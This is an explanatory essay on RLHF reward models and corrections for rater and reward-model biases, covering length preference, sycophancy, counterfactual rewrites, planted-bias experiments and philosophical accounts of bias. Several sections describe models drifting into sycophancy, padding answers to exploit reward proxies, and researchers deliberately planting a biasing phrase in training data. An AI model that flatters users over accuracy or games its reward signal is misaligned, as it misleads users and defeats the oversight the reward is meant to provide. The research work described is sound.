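# Correcting human rater biases in reward models, and what the corrections presuppose

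## How human approval becomes a reward, and what makes a judgement biased

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as being helpful or striking the right tone, because a person who cannot define a good answer can often still say which of two is better. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one stage of post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into a usable assistant.

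*Raters* are the people who compare or score a model's answers, either as hired workers or as users giving feedback. They tend to prefer longer answers, and answers with a more confident tone, even when a hedged answer would better reflect what is known. They also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, which feeds *sycophancy*, a model's habit of affirming what a user believes at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Developers worry about all three tendencies, and they and other researchers have built corrections for each. Any such correction assumes that raters' approval can be wrong, and therefore that the quality of an answer doesn't depend only on whether raters approve of it.

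### From comparisons to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next they record which of two answers to a prompt a rater chooses, and use these preference data to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they have the language model (called the *policy*) write answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

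The choices can come from different sources. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets. In the first, people labelled about 19,600 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. The second has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange and uses upvotes in place of a rater's judgement. The third has 40,000 dialogue pairs and involves no human choices. Its makers generated the better and worse answers automatically, for instance by adding an instruction to be unhelpful.

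A choice between two answers is not yet a score, so a designer needs a rule that links them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score *r* and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between the scores:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. A single score therefore doesn't show how good an answer is.

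The model assumes that one hidden number per answer explains the choices, but real choices violate this assumption. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, points out that people's preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, because a different attribute decides each comparison. A single score also hides differences between raters. If 62% of choices go to answer A, the score gap is the same whether every rater leans slightly towards A or 62% of raters always choose A and the rest never do.

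### From a score to a trained model

A policy that chased the score alone could wander into strange text that happens to score well, since the reward signal is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective". Training therefore maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the quantity to maximise is

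average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The larger β is, the weaker the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, the ideal solution multiplies the probability that the starting model gave each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Training of this kind therefore reweights answers that the starting model could already have produced.

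*Best-of-N* sampling has a similar effect without further training. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. N serves the same purpose as β.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, under both methods, a feature of the answers becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated, among the starting model's own answers, with a weight that rises with the reward. The pressure can therefore amplify a lean that is already in the scores, but on their analysis it does not create one. The lean has to come from the reward model, so its source must be there or in whatever shaped that model.

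### What a 62% preference can mean

Suppose that raters see many pairs of answers, one longer than the other, and choose the longer one 62% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the average score gap that reproduces this is ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. Suppose too that quality and a liking for length simply add up on the score scale. Then the 0.49 can break down in any number of ways, of which these are four:

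| Gap due to quality | Gap due to length preference | Total | How often raters indifferent to length would choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 56% |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 50% |
| −0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 45% |

In the first row, the longer answers are better, and raters prefer them for that reason. In the last row, the longer answers are slightly worse, but the raters' liking for length outweighs the difference in quality. The comparisons look the same in every row. If a developer subtracts 0.49 from the longer answers' scores, the correction is right in the third row, removes credit for real quality in the first (an *overcorrection*), and is too small in the last.

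More data reduces the effect of random mistakes, because a rater who occasionally clicks the wrong button errs in both directions and the errors average out. It does not remove a bias that all the raters share. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training policies directly from comparisons, proves that the reward can absorb such a bias as it would any real merit of an answer.

A lean of this size also grows under optimisation. Suppose the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, and every long answer scores 0.49 higher than a short one. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes long answers 62% of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 5, it writes them 92% of the time. Best-of-4 sampling returns a long answer unless all four drafts are short, so it returns one about 94% of the time. These are toy figures, but a β of 5 is not extreme. Singhal and colleagues used a penalty weight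 of 0.04 as their standard setting, which corresponds to a β of 25, although actual training only approximates the ideal policy and reward scales differ between models.

The 62% is also an illustration, though a fairly realistic one. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and language models judge answers in many languages, found that when two answers differed by 40 to 100 words, model judges picked the longer one about 60% of the time, and people did so slightly more often. Beyond 100 words, the preference weakened. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, reports that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length had a modest effect on the odds of being chosen. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no preference for longer answers in its own feedback data, but warns that this does not show people are indifferent to length in general.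 The size of the preference therefore depends a lot on the task and on how the comparison is set up, so a correction tuned on one dataset may be too large or too small for another.

It is also unclear how much of raters' preference for longer answers is a fault. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) suggests that raters want detail, which makes answers longer, and that attributing their preference to length alone is an oversimplification. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a length correction, but its limitations leave open whether human preference is really independent of length, since raters typically reward thorough explanations with supporting evidence and users sometimes explicitly ask for long answers. When users do ask, a longer answer is better by any reasonable measure, and the preference for it needs no correction.

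### Two accounts of bias

Calling the length preference in the third row a bias, but not the judgement of quality in the first row, assumes a view of what bias is. The word came into English in the 1500s from lawn bowls, where players rolled a ball weighted with lead on one side so that it curved. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, recounts this history in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), in a passage reprinted by Princeton Alumni Weekly. On his *norm-theoretic* account, a bias is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, much as the ball is pulled away from a straight path. A standard of correctness is whatever a judgement has to match to avoid being mistaken. For a referee it is the rules of the game applied impartially, and for a coin it is landing heads half the time.

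A bias is systematic, unlike a slip, but it need not come from a fixed trait of character. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that a rater's labels shift with the rater's state during the work. Such a shift would follow a pattern, so it could also be a bias in Kelly's sense.

The rival *functional* account describes bias by what it does, without reference to any standard. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, starts from the plain meaning of the word, a bent or tendency. A bent coin is biased, but that is only a problem if someone bets with it against people who think it is fair. She argues that minds need such tendencies because their evidence always fits many hypotheses, and something other than evidence has to rule some out. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the example of human vision, which assumes that light comes from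 above and uses this to settle whether a shaded disc bulges out or curves in. The assumption is usually right under the sun, but it would be wrong for a deep-sea creature lit from below. In machine learning, the same idea is called *inductive bias*, the assumptions a program needs to generalise from its training examples to new cases.

The functional account fits raters rather well. A rater with a few minutes and two dense answers cannot check everything, and length is a usable cue to how much work went into a text. Antony holds that bad biases are bad because they operate in the wrong setting. One could argue that length, likewise, may work well enough as a cue with human writers, who need effort to write more, but fail with a language model that can pad effortlessly. But that diagnosis assumes that length should indicate something, such as accuracy or usefulness, and that it now does so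 less often. The functional account alone does not establish what length should indicate. Johnson grants as much when she writes that a neutral notion of bias needs a further theory to separate the good biases from the bad.

Kelly's account also has trouble with systematic departures from a standard that do not look like biases. Johnson mentions a person who always mispronounces "Gödel". Kelly's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who calls the same foul wrongly every time, equally against both teams, and who seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly replies that he is offering an explication, a cleaned-up notion that may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases, rather than a strict definition.

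Kelly also distinguishes two senses of "bias". A bias in the pejorative sense departs from a genuine norm and deserves criticism, while a bias in the non-pejorative sense departs only from a standard of correctness, as with the coin, and nobody is to blame. (Johnson's survey presents Kelly as holding that all bias is bad, which overlooks the second sense.) The philosopher Selim Berker argues in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) that the distinction cannot serve Kelly's purposes, including answering counterexamples, and that we should be suspicious of the idea that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), disputes the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. It also maintains, against Johnson, that many paradigm cases of bias have little to do with evidence that fits several hypotheses.

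Work on reward models can leave much of this dispute open. Correcting a score means bringing it closer to what is correct, which requires a standard that the score departs from. Of the two accounts, only Kelly's makes such a departure part of bias, but that does not show his theory is true. Even if the reviewer is right that the incompetent referee is not biased, the league would still want the calls corrected. A developer can likewise accept the functional account of why raters lean towards length and then add a standard by which the lean is a mistake. Without such a standard, finding the lean and calling it a bias in Antony's neutral sense does not give the developer a reason to remove it. Berker's objection is a useful caution here. If the word "bias" always implies error, then a paper that reports a "length bias" based only on a correlation is claiming that the raters are mistaken, and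 still needs to argue for that.

In the essay *Good bias*, the psychologist Stafford finds the same gap in research on human judgement. He writes that researchers must assume a standard in order to identify a bias, and that this standard often gets less scrutiny than people's failures to meet it. He prefers signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime studies of radar operators and treats bias as a lean towards one of two errors, false alarms or misses. A fire alarm rightly leans heavily towards false alarms, because a miss can kill. Nobody can build an alarm with no lean. But even with this approach, one must know whether there was a fire to count the errors, and how harmful each error is to judge which lean is best.

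Choosing a standard is harder than it may sound. Kelly counts a norm of truth among the norms that bias can violate. The reviewer also objects to this, because a person can reach a false belief by following misleading evidence without being biased. People who once believed that the sun circles the earth, for example, were following the evidence they had. A rater who cannot check a claim, and who picks the confident answer because confidence usually goes with knowledge, may be in the same position. That choice is a mistake when measured against the truth, but it may be perfectly sensible given what the rater could have known. A developer can have good reason to correct the resulting scores in either case, but it is fair to call the raters biased only under some standards.

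### Rater bias and reward-model bias

A term like "length bias" can mean either that the reward model departs from its raters' judgements or that those judgements depart from some other standard. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish the two.

Suppose that a reward model trained on the choices of the raters who prefer the longer answer 62% of the time puts the average gap at 1.10 instead of 0.49. A gap of 1.10 implies that they would choose the longer answer 75% of the time. This overestimate is *reward-model bias*, judged against the raters' own choices. Reducing the gap to 0.49 makes the model match its raters more closely, without implying that the raters were wrong. Reducing it to zero implies that their 62% was itself an error, and so that raw approval, meaning what raters in fact chose, is mistaken. This is a claim of *rater bias*, and it needs a standard from outside the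 comparisons.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes both claims within a few lines. It finds that chosen answers are generally longer than rejected ones and takes this as a sign of length bias in human labelling, which places the fault with the raters. It then says that the reward model learns a spurious correlation and wrongly treats length as a factor in human preference. On this second account, the raters wanted detail and the fault lies in the model. Each claim could be true, but they need different evidence, and a correction for one may do nothing for the other.

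Singhal and colleagues come closer to separating the raters' bias from the reward model's. All three of their datasets favoured longer answers only slightly. Yet the scores from the reward model trained on the question-answering data had a 0.72 correlation with length, and the model agreed with the raters' choices on fresh pairs just 61.5% of the time. They conclude that reward models are the dominant source of the problem because a small imbalance in the data easily influences them. But the correlation measures how consistently scores rise with length, not how steeply. A reward model that had learned only that longer answers win 62% of the time could show a very high correlation and still match the raters' average preference for length exactly. Its errors would be in the pairs where raters reliably chose a short answer for its content and the model scored the long one higher.

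Shapira and colleagues, writing about agreement with users, look for the source of the bias in the human feedback. When a unit test or proof checker supplies the reward, they treat a systematic bias in the scores as a fault in the specification. A reward learned from preferences is supposed to reflect the people who gave them, so they attribute a systematic bias there to the feedback. That inference is sound to the extent that the reward model fits its raters, and the results of Singhal and colleagues are a reason to check the fit first. This is fairly easy to do by setting some comparisons aside during training and seeing whether the model's probabilities match the raters' choices. But no number of these comparisons can test the claim that the raters themselves are biased, because their choices are what is in dispute. Anyone who makes that claim has to treat approval as evidence of something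 else, and say what would count as getting that right.

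## Correcting the reward model toward the raters' own verdicts

The most modest correction accepts the raters' judgement and tries to make the reward model match it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features common in model-written text: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They collected human judgements on pairs of answers, counted how often reward models disagreed with those judgements, and then retrained the models against each feature. On average the retraining brought the models closer to the raters, but on sycophancy it appears to have moved them further away.

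### Pairs that differ in one feature

In ordinary preference data, features are correlated. If the negative answers in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises only typos will appear to penalise negativity. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use this example to argue for counterfactual pairs, in which a language model rewrites an answer to change one feature and nothing else.

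Rewriting brings a problem of its own. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites, whatever change they asked for. Comparing an original with its rewrite would then credit the feature with the effect of cleaner spelling. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. One rewrite adds the feature, another takes it out again, and the comparison is between these two versions, which both have clean spelling. The effect of the feature is the average, over many answers, of

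score(rewrite with the feature) − score(rewrite of that rewrite, without the feature)

Reber and colleagues prove that the side effects cancel in this average if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score without interacting with the feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this procedure to make their pairs. For instance, the jargon version of an answer about exercise has "hemodynamic homeostasis" where the plain version has a reference to healthy blood pressure. The assumption about direction looks doubtful for some features, such as vagueness. To make an answer vague, they asked for a broad overview that touches on many aspects. To make it less vague, they asked for more depth on the most relevant aspect, which isn't the reverse of the first change. The side effects also cancel only on average, so any single pair may differ in other ways. Raters and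 reward models judge the same pair, so a disagreement between them is real, but the feature need not be the cause.

For each feature, the researchers had three people judge each of 100 pairs and took the majority verdict. For every feature except vagueness, the raters were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, recruited through the online platform Prolific, and they could declare a tie. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about research on language processing and often required specialist knowledge.

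### Skew and miscalibration

Two measures summarise how a reward model treats the pairs:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. (It has nothing to do with whether an answer expresses the right degree of confidence, which is the usual sense of calibration.)

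Raters have a skew too, and Bharadwaj and colleagues hold that a reward model's skew should ideally be close to theirs. But a model with the same skew can still disagree with the raters' verdicts. If raters choose the agreeable answer in only the first two of four pairs, and the model scores it higher in only the last two, they disagree on every pair even though both have a skew of 50%.

If the raters are the standard, a reward model's strong preference may not be a bias. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and raters chose it about as often. The models looked almost neutral on jargon, scoring the jargon version higher 47.5% of the time, but raters chose that version just 20.9% of the time.

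Across the five features, the four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with the raters'. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs. The models tended to score responses with these features higher, while the raters slightly preferred responses without them. The raters' average also hides their strong preference for structure, one of the five features.

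To see where the models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one answer was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. They attribute these choices to human annotators, but most of them probably were not human. All four models learned from the Skywork collection, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list who labelled each part of it. Of its 81,973 pairs, another reward model called ArmoRM labelled 59,539, and GPT-4 labelled 8,504. The list gives humans as the annotators of the other 13,930, but for 6,709 of these a rule picked the winner: refusals beat compliance when the prompt was harmful, and lost to it when the prompt was harmless. That leaves 7,221 pairs, about 9%, in which people's ratings of helpfulness decided the outcome. (Bharadwaj and colleagues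 used version 0.2 of the collection, which may differ slightly from this count.)

The 65.5% is therefore mainly evidence about ArmoRM's scores. It only weakly supports the idea that human choices reflected a mild preference for lists and that reward models then exaggerated it. Some of the models' disagreement with the Prolific raters may exist because the models learned from another reward model.

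### Training on counterfactual pairs

To correct the reward model, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, keeping the original chosen answer as the preferred one. In these new pairs (500 for sycophancy, 1,000 for length), the feature appears only in the rejected answer, so training lowers the score the model gives it.

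Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the raters' fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Results on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The separate features fared very differently:

| Feature | Models' skew before training, compared with raters' | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
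|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | higher | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | higher | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | higher | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | equal | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | lower | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. The largest is for vagueness, where the judges were three of the authors, who regard vagueness as a flaw. Excluding vagueness lowers the average improvement from 7 points to about 3 over the other four features.

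### The sycophancy result

Before the repair, the reward models favoured sycophantic answers less often than raters did. Training against sycophancy widened that gap, and miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, so the models got worse by the paper's own measure. The paper attributes this to "overcorrection" of a bias that was already conservative. But it also describes sycophancy as a fault that can reinforce users' biases and make answers less objective, and on that view a model that rewards sycophancy less has improved.

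The two verdicts conflict because the paper uses two standards. Its measure of miscalibration treats the human majority as correct, but its extra training pairs, which were made without consulting the raters, treat the feature as a defect. Where raters like a feature less than the reward model does, as with jargon, both standards call for the same change. They conflict only where raters like the feature at least as much as the model does. The same training might have counted as a success on other models. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three language models as judges, and these chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, against roughly 50% for people. Lowering the judges' rate would at first have brought it closer to the raters'.

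A developer who accepts the raters' verdicts should have trained the reward models to favour agreeable answers slightly more. One who thinks sycophancy is a flaw regardless of what raters choose can keep the repair, but can no longer treat a rise in miscalibration as a sign that something went wrong, and so needs another test of success.

This rise may be noise. Its interval runs from −11.0 to 18.7, and if the base is the 85 pairs with a clear majority, it amounts to about three pairs. The raters also often disagreed with each other. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds, so a rate of 74.1% for sycophancy implies that only about 22% of verdicts were unanimous, slightly below the 25% expected if three raters tossed coins. But the conflict between the standards does not depend on the size of the rise, since the extra pairs would train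 the reward model against sycophancy whatever the raters' verdicts were.

It is also not obvious that these raters were making a mistake. The instruction for the sycophantic versions was to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without going over the top. The questions expressed opinions, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so some raters may have approved of ordinary courtesy. Approving of agreement with false beliefs would be more serious, but different evidence is needed to show that raters do this.

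### Planting a bias in the data

An experimenter can avoid the question of whether raters are mistaken by planting a bias that did not come from them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, did this with prompts in which a user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer 80% of the time and to the rejected one otherwise. After training with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. With the better of their two corrected reward models, the figure was 19.78%. But the user's suggestion was always correct, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that a correction can weaken a planted association, but it provides little evidence about agreeing at the expense of accuracy.

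In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted the same phrase in 20%, 40% or 80% of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-annotated dataset. In the altered pairs, they added the phrase to the chosen answer 30%, 50% or 70% of the time and to the rejected answer otherwise. They kept the original labels as the truth. They tested on one set of unaltered pairs and one "adversarial" set in which the phrase always appears in the rejected answer.

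Their correction, DIR, adds a small classifier that tries to work out from the reward model's internal representation which answer has the planted feature. Training rewards the model for predicting the recorded choice and penalises it when its representation gives the feature away. The aim is to maximise

I(predicted choice; prompt and answers) − λ × I(predicted choice; planted feature)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another, and λ sets the strength of the correction. In their tests on length, a λ of 10 reduced the bias further than a λ of 1 but also made the model worse at learning preferences, which they too call "over-correction".

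The comparison was with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and with InfoRM, which compresses the internal representation without targeting any named feature. These are some of the accuracies, with the unaltered test first and the adversarial test second:

| Data altered | Phrase in chosen answer | Ordinary model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 84.4 / 82.6 | 86.3 / 87.2 | 87.4 / 88.6 |
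| 80% | 70% | 86.4 / 79.7 | 86.4 / 84.0 | 87.2 / 86.2 |
| 40% | 30% | 86.0 / 88.9 | 88.1 / 90.3 | 87.4 / 93.9 |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3 / 90.7 | 89.5 / 91.9 | 88.0 / 92.2 |

The second row is the clearest evidence for the method. The ordinary model learned to favour the phrase and lost 6.7 points when the phrase marked the wrong answer, while DIR lost only 1.0. In the last two rows, the phrase usually appeared in the rejected answer during training, so a model could learn to penalise it and score higher on the adversarial test as a result. A model that ignored the phrase should do about equally well on both tests. In the third row, DIR scored 6.5 points higher on the adversarial test, compared with 2.9 for the ordinary model, which suggests that the phrase still affected DIR's scores. Li and colleagues call DIR the most consistent method. It usually comes first, but InfoRM beats it in six of the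 27 comparisons in the full table, which has no error bars.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues planted a preference for formatting in the training data. They falsely labelled a bold version as better than an otherwise identical plain one in only 0.7% of the pairs, and did the same for lists in 1.4%. This made an ordinary reward model favour bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the 50% that Li and colleagues treat as ideal. But the raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose the structured version nearly nine times out of ten, so a reward model at 50% would be badly miscalibrated by that paper's standard.

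### Which approval?

A correction to a reward model need not treat raters' approval as fallible or appeal to some other standard. Suppose a designer thinks a good answer is simply one that raters approve of. This designer still has good reason to remove the preference for the planted phrase, because an experimenter slipped it into the data and it distorts the reward model's measure of what raters approve of. The same goes for jargon, which the reward models scored well more often than the raters chose it. Correcting reward-model bias is therefore compatible with treating approval as the goal, and equally compatible with treating it as evidence that an answer is good.

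Even correcting for the planted phrase requires a small assumption. The original raters never saw "Yes, you are right." in those answers, and some might have liked it enough to change their choice in a close comparison. Keeping the old labels assumes that they would not have, or that it should not matter if they had. A designer who cared only about the raters' approval would have to ask them to compare the answers again with the phrase included.

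Asking raters again would not yield a single answer, because their choices depend on the comparison. They chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time in the controlled pairs, whereas longer answers were preferred slightly more often in all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied. Responses with more jargon won 54.4% of the time in the training sample but 20.9% in the controlled pairs, while the rate for more structured responses rose from 65.5% to nearly 90%. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable in isolation. It also matters that a reward model made most of the choices in the training sample. The length result has a simpler explanation. The rewriting instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which means adding padding, not the extra detail that raters may want from a longer answer.

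A designer who wants to maximise approval therefore has to choose between approval as measured by controlled pairs and approval as measured by ordinary comparisons. Controlled pairs show more clearly what raters think of a single feature, but few users ever see an answer next to a padded version of it. Ordinary comparisons are closer to what users see, but they mix the feature with everything that tends to accompany it. The designer could ask the raters which measure to use, but their answer might also depend on how the question is asked.

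## Correcting the preference for longer answers

Length is easy to measure, and researchers have proposed many ways to correct reward models for it. Every correction relies on an assumption, stated or not, about how long an answer ought to be, which is harder to determine.

### How much of the gain was length

When Singhal and colleagues trained policies on their three datasets, the answers got longer each time and the reward rose too. To find out how much of the rise came from length alone, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared scores within each bin before and after training. If training had only made answers longer, more answers would have fallen into higher-scoring bins, but the scores within each bin would have stayed the same.

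| Dataset | Average tokens before and after training | Total reward gain | Gain within length bins | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| Dialogue | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure is rough because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bins. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the answers stayed closer in length and the share was 15%. The technical answers were already near the maximum length, so they could gain little by getting longer.

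Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. Policies trained this way beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, about the same as policies trained with the learned reward models (58%, 58% and 63%). This is weaker evidence against the reward models than it appears, because the judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may also favor long answers. Training for length also changed more than length. On the open-ended questions, the policy trained this way averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight drafts from the starting model gave 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetitive filler, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more.

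In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) later tested ten of the top-ranked reward models of August 2024 and found a strong preference for longer answers in eight. By 2026, however, some newer reward models penalized long answers, at least in mathematics.

### A fixed price per token

The simplest correction charges for every token:

corrected reward = reward − α × number of tokens

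Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer A says yes and gives the usual dose, with 150 tokens and a reward of 2.0. Answer B adds a caveat about blood thinners, which brings it to 300 tokens and a reward of 2.6. A length penalty of 0.5 per 100 tokens reduces A's reward to 2.0 − 0.75 = 1.25 and B's to 2.6 − 1.50 = 1.10, so A now ranks above B. Any penalty above 0.4 per 100 tokens would reverse the order, because B's extra 150 tokens raised its reward by 0.6.

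The penalty has overcorrected if the caveat is a clear warning that some users need, but it has removed credit for padding if the caveat is a long-winded suggestion to ask a doctor. The formula is the same in both cases because it doesn't account for the content of the tokens.

A length penalty is hard to set even when the designer knows what it should achieve. Reward models score on different scales, so a penalty that is large for one can be negligible for another. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.001 per character from the scores of 33 reward models. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, and they report that the penalty left models preferring shorter answers. The same penalty also has a larger effect on datasets whose answers differ more in length.

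The right length penalty can also change while the policy trains. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that the relation between reward and length shifts as the policy's answers change. Singhal and colleagues tied their penalty to the current spread of the rewards, but training failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets. On the third, the average answer shrank from 94 tokens to 72, and the policy won only 44% of comparisons with one trained without the penalty.

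### Separate scores for length and quality

ODIN builds the correction into the reward model. The model's last layer produces two numbers for each answer, a quality score and a length score, and training requires their sum to predict the raters' choices in the usual Bradley-Terry way. A further term pushes the two apart. Training minimises

|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length)

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The lowest possible value is −1, which the model reaches when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score tracks it perfectly. The designer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

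Under this scheme, the caveat can still earn answer B a higher quality score than answer A, but the quality score cannot reflect any general tendency for longer answers to be better. If raters prefer long answers partly because these usually contain more of what they need, the scheme counts that part of their preference in the length score and discards it.

Chen and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against the average length of its answers to see which method did best at a given length. ODIN did better than a fixed penalty, but they ran fewer experiments with the penalty because their computing power was limited.

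### Subtracting the curve

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model alone and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They also assume that, on average, the true reward is no higher for long answers than for short ones. It follows that any rise in the average score with length is bias, which one can estimate and subtract:

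1. Score a large batch of answers and record their lengths.
2. For each answer, take the others of similar length and fit a straight line through their scores, giving the nearest lengths the most weight.
3. Subtract the line's value at that length from the answer's score.

The many short lines form a curve, so the correction for an extra token can vary with length. Suppose the curve is at 1.8 for 150 tokens and 2.2 for 300. Subtracting these values leaves answer A with 0.2 and answer B with 0.4, so B still scores higher. If the curve were at 2.5 for 300 tokens, B would be left with only 0.1 and would score lower than A. In effect, the method compares each answer with a typical answer of the same length. Correcting 300,000 scores this way took only 30 seconds on one processor.

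A variant that first applies a fixed penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across the 33 models. But the shorter answer is correct 60% of the time on this benchmark, so a correction that marks down long answers will tend to score well. Huang and colleagues got the best results when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias, which leaves a preference for short answers. They accept that the ideal correlation between length and reward on this benchmark is slightly negative. Their central assumption, that quality does not vary with length on average, is therefore false on their main benchmark.

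They also used corrected rewards to train policies, whose scores improved by about 7 to 9.5 points on a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that discounts length. This is weak support, because the benchmark and the correction both discount length. Better evidence comes from eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Training lowered the policies' scores on these, but by less when the rewards were corrected for length. The fixed penalty also made the drop smaller.

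*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a small neural network to learn the curve relating answer length to reward, then retrains the reward model so that its scores no longer follow that curve. Training alternates between the two every eight steps. The fitted curve rises steeply for short answers, flattens for longer ones and in some cases dips at the end. If this is the shape of the bias, a fixed penalty per token corrects short answers too little and long ones too much.

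The correction made the reward model more accurate on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter answer and less accurate on pairs where they had chosen the longer one, with a slight loss overall. The paper denies that this is a loss of ability, noting that raters chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs, so a model could get 58% right by always picking the longer answer. This is a fair criticism of the uncorrected model, but equal accuracy on both kinds of pair is not obviously the right goal. If raters do lean towards longer answers, a model that ignores this will predict their choices slightly less well.

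### Removing a direction from the model

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its *activation*, and computes the score from that. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction in these activations that corresponds to length. They average the activations of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the difference to length one. Call the resulting direction *p*. For any new answer with activation *h*, they remove whatever part of *h* lies along it:

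corrected *h* = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

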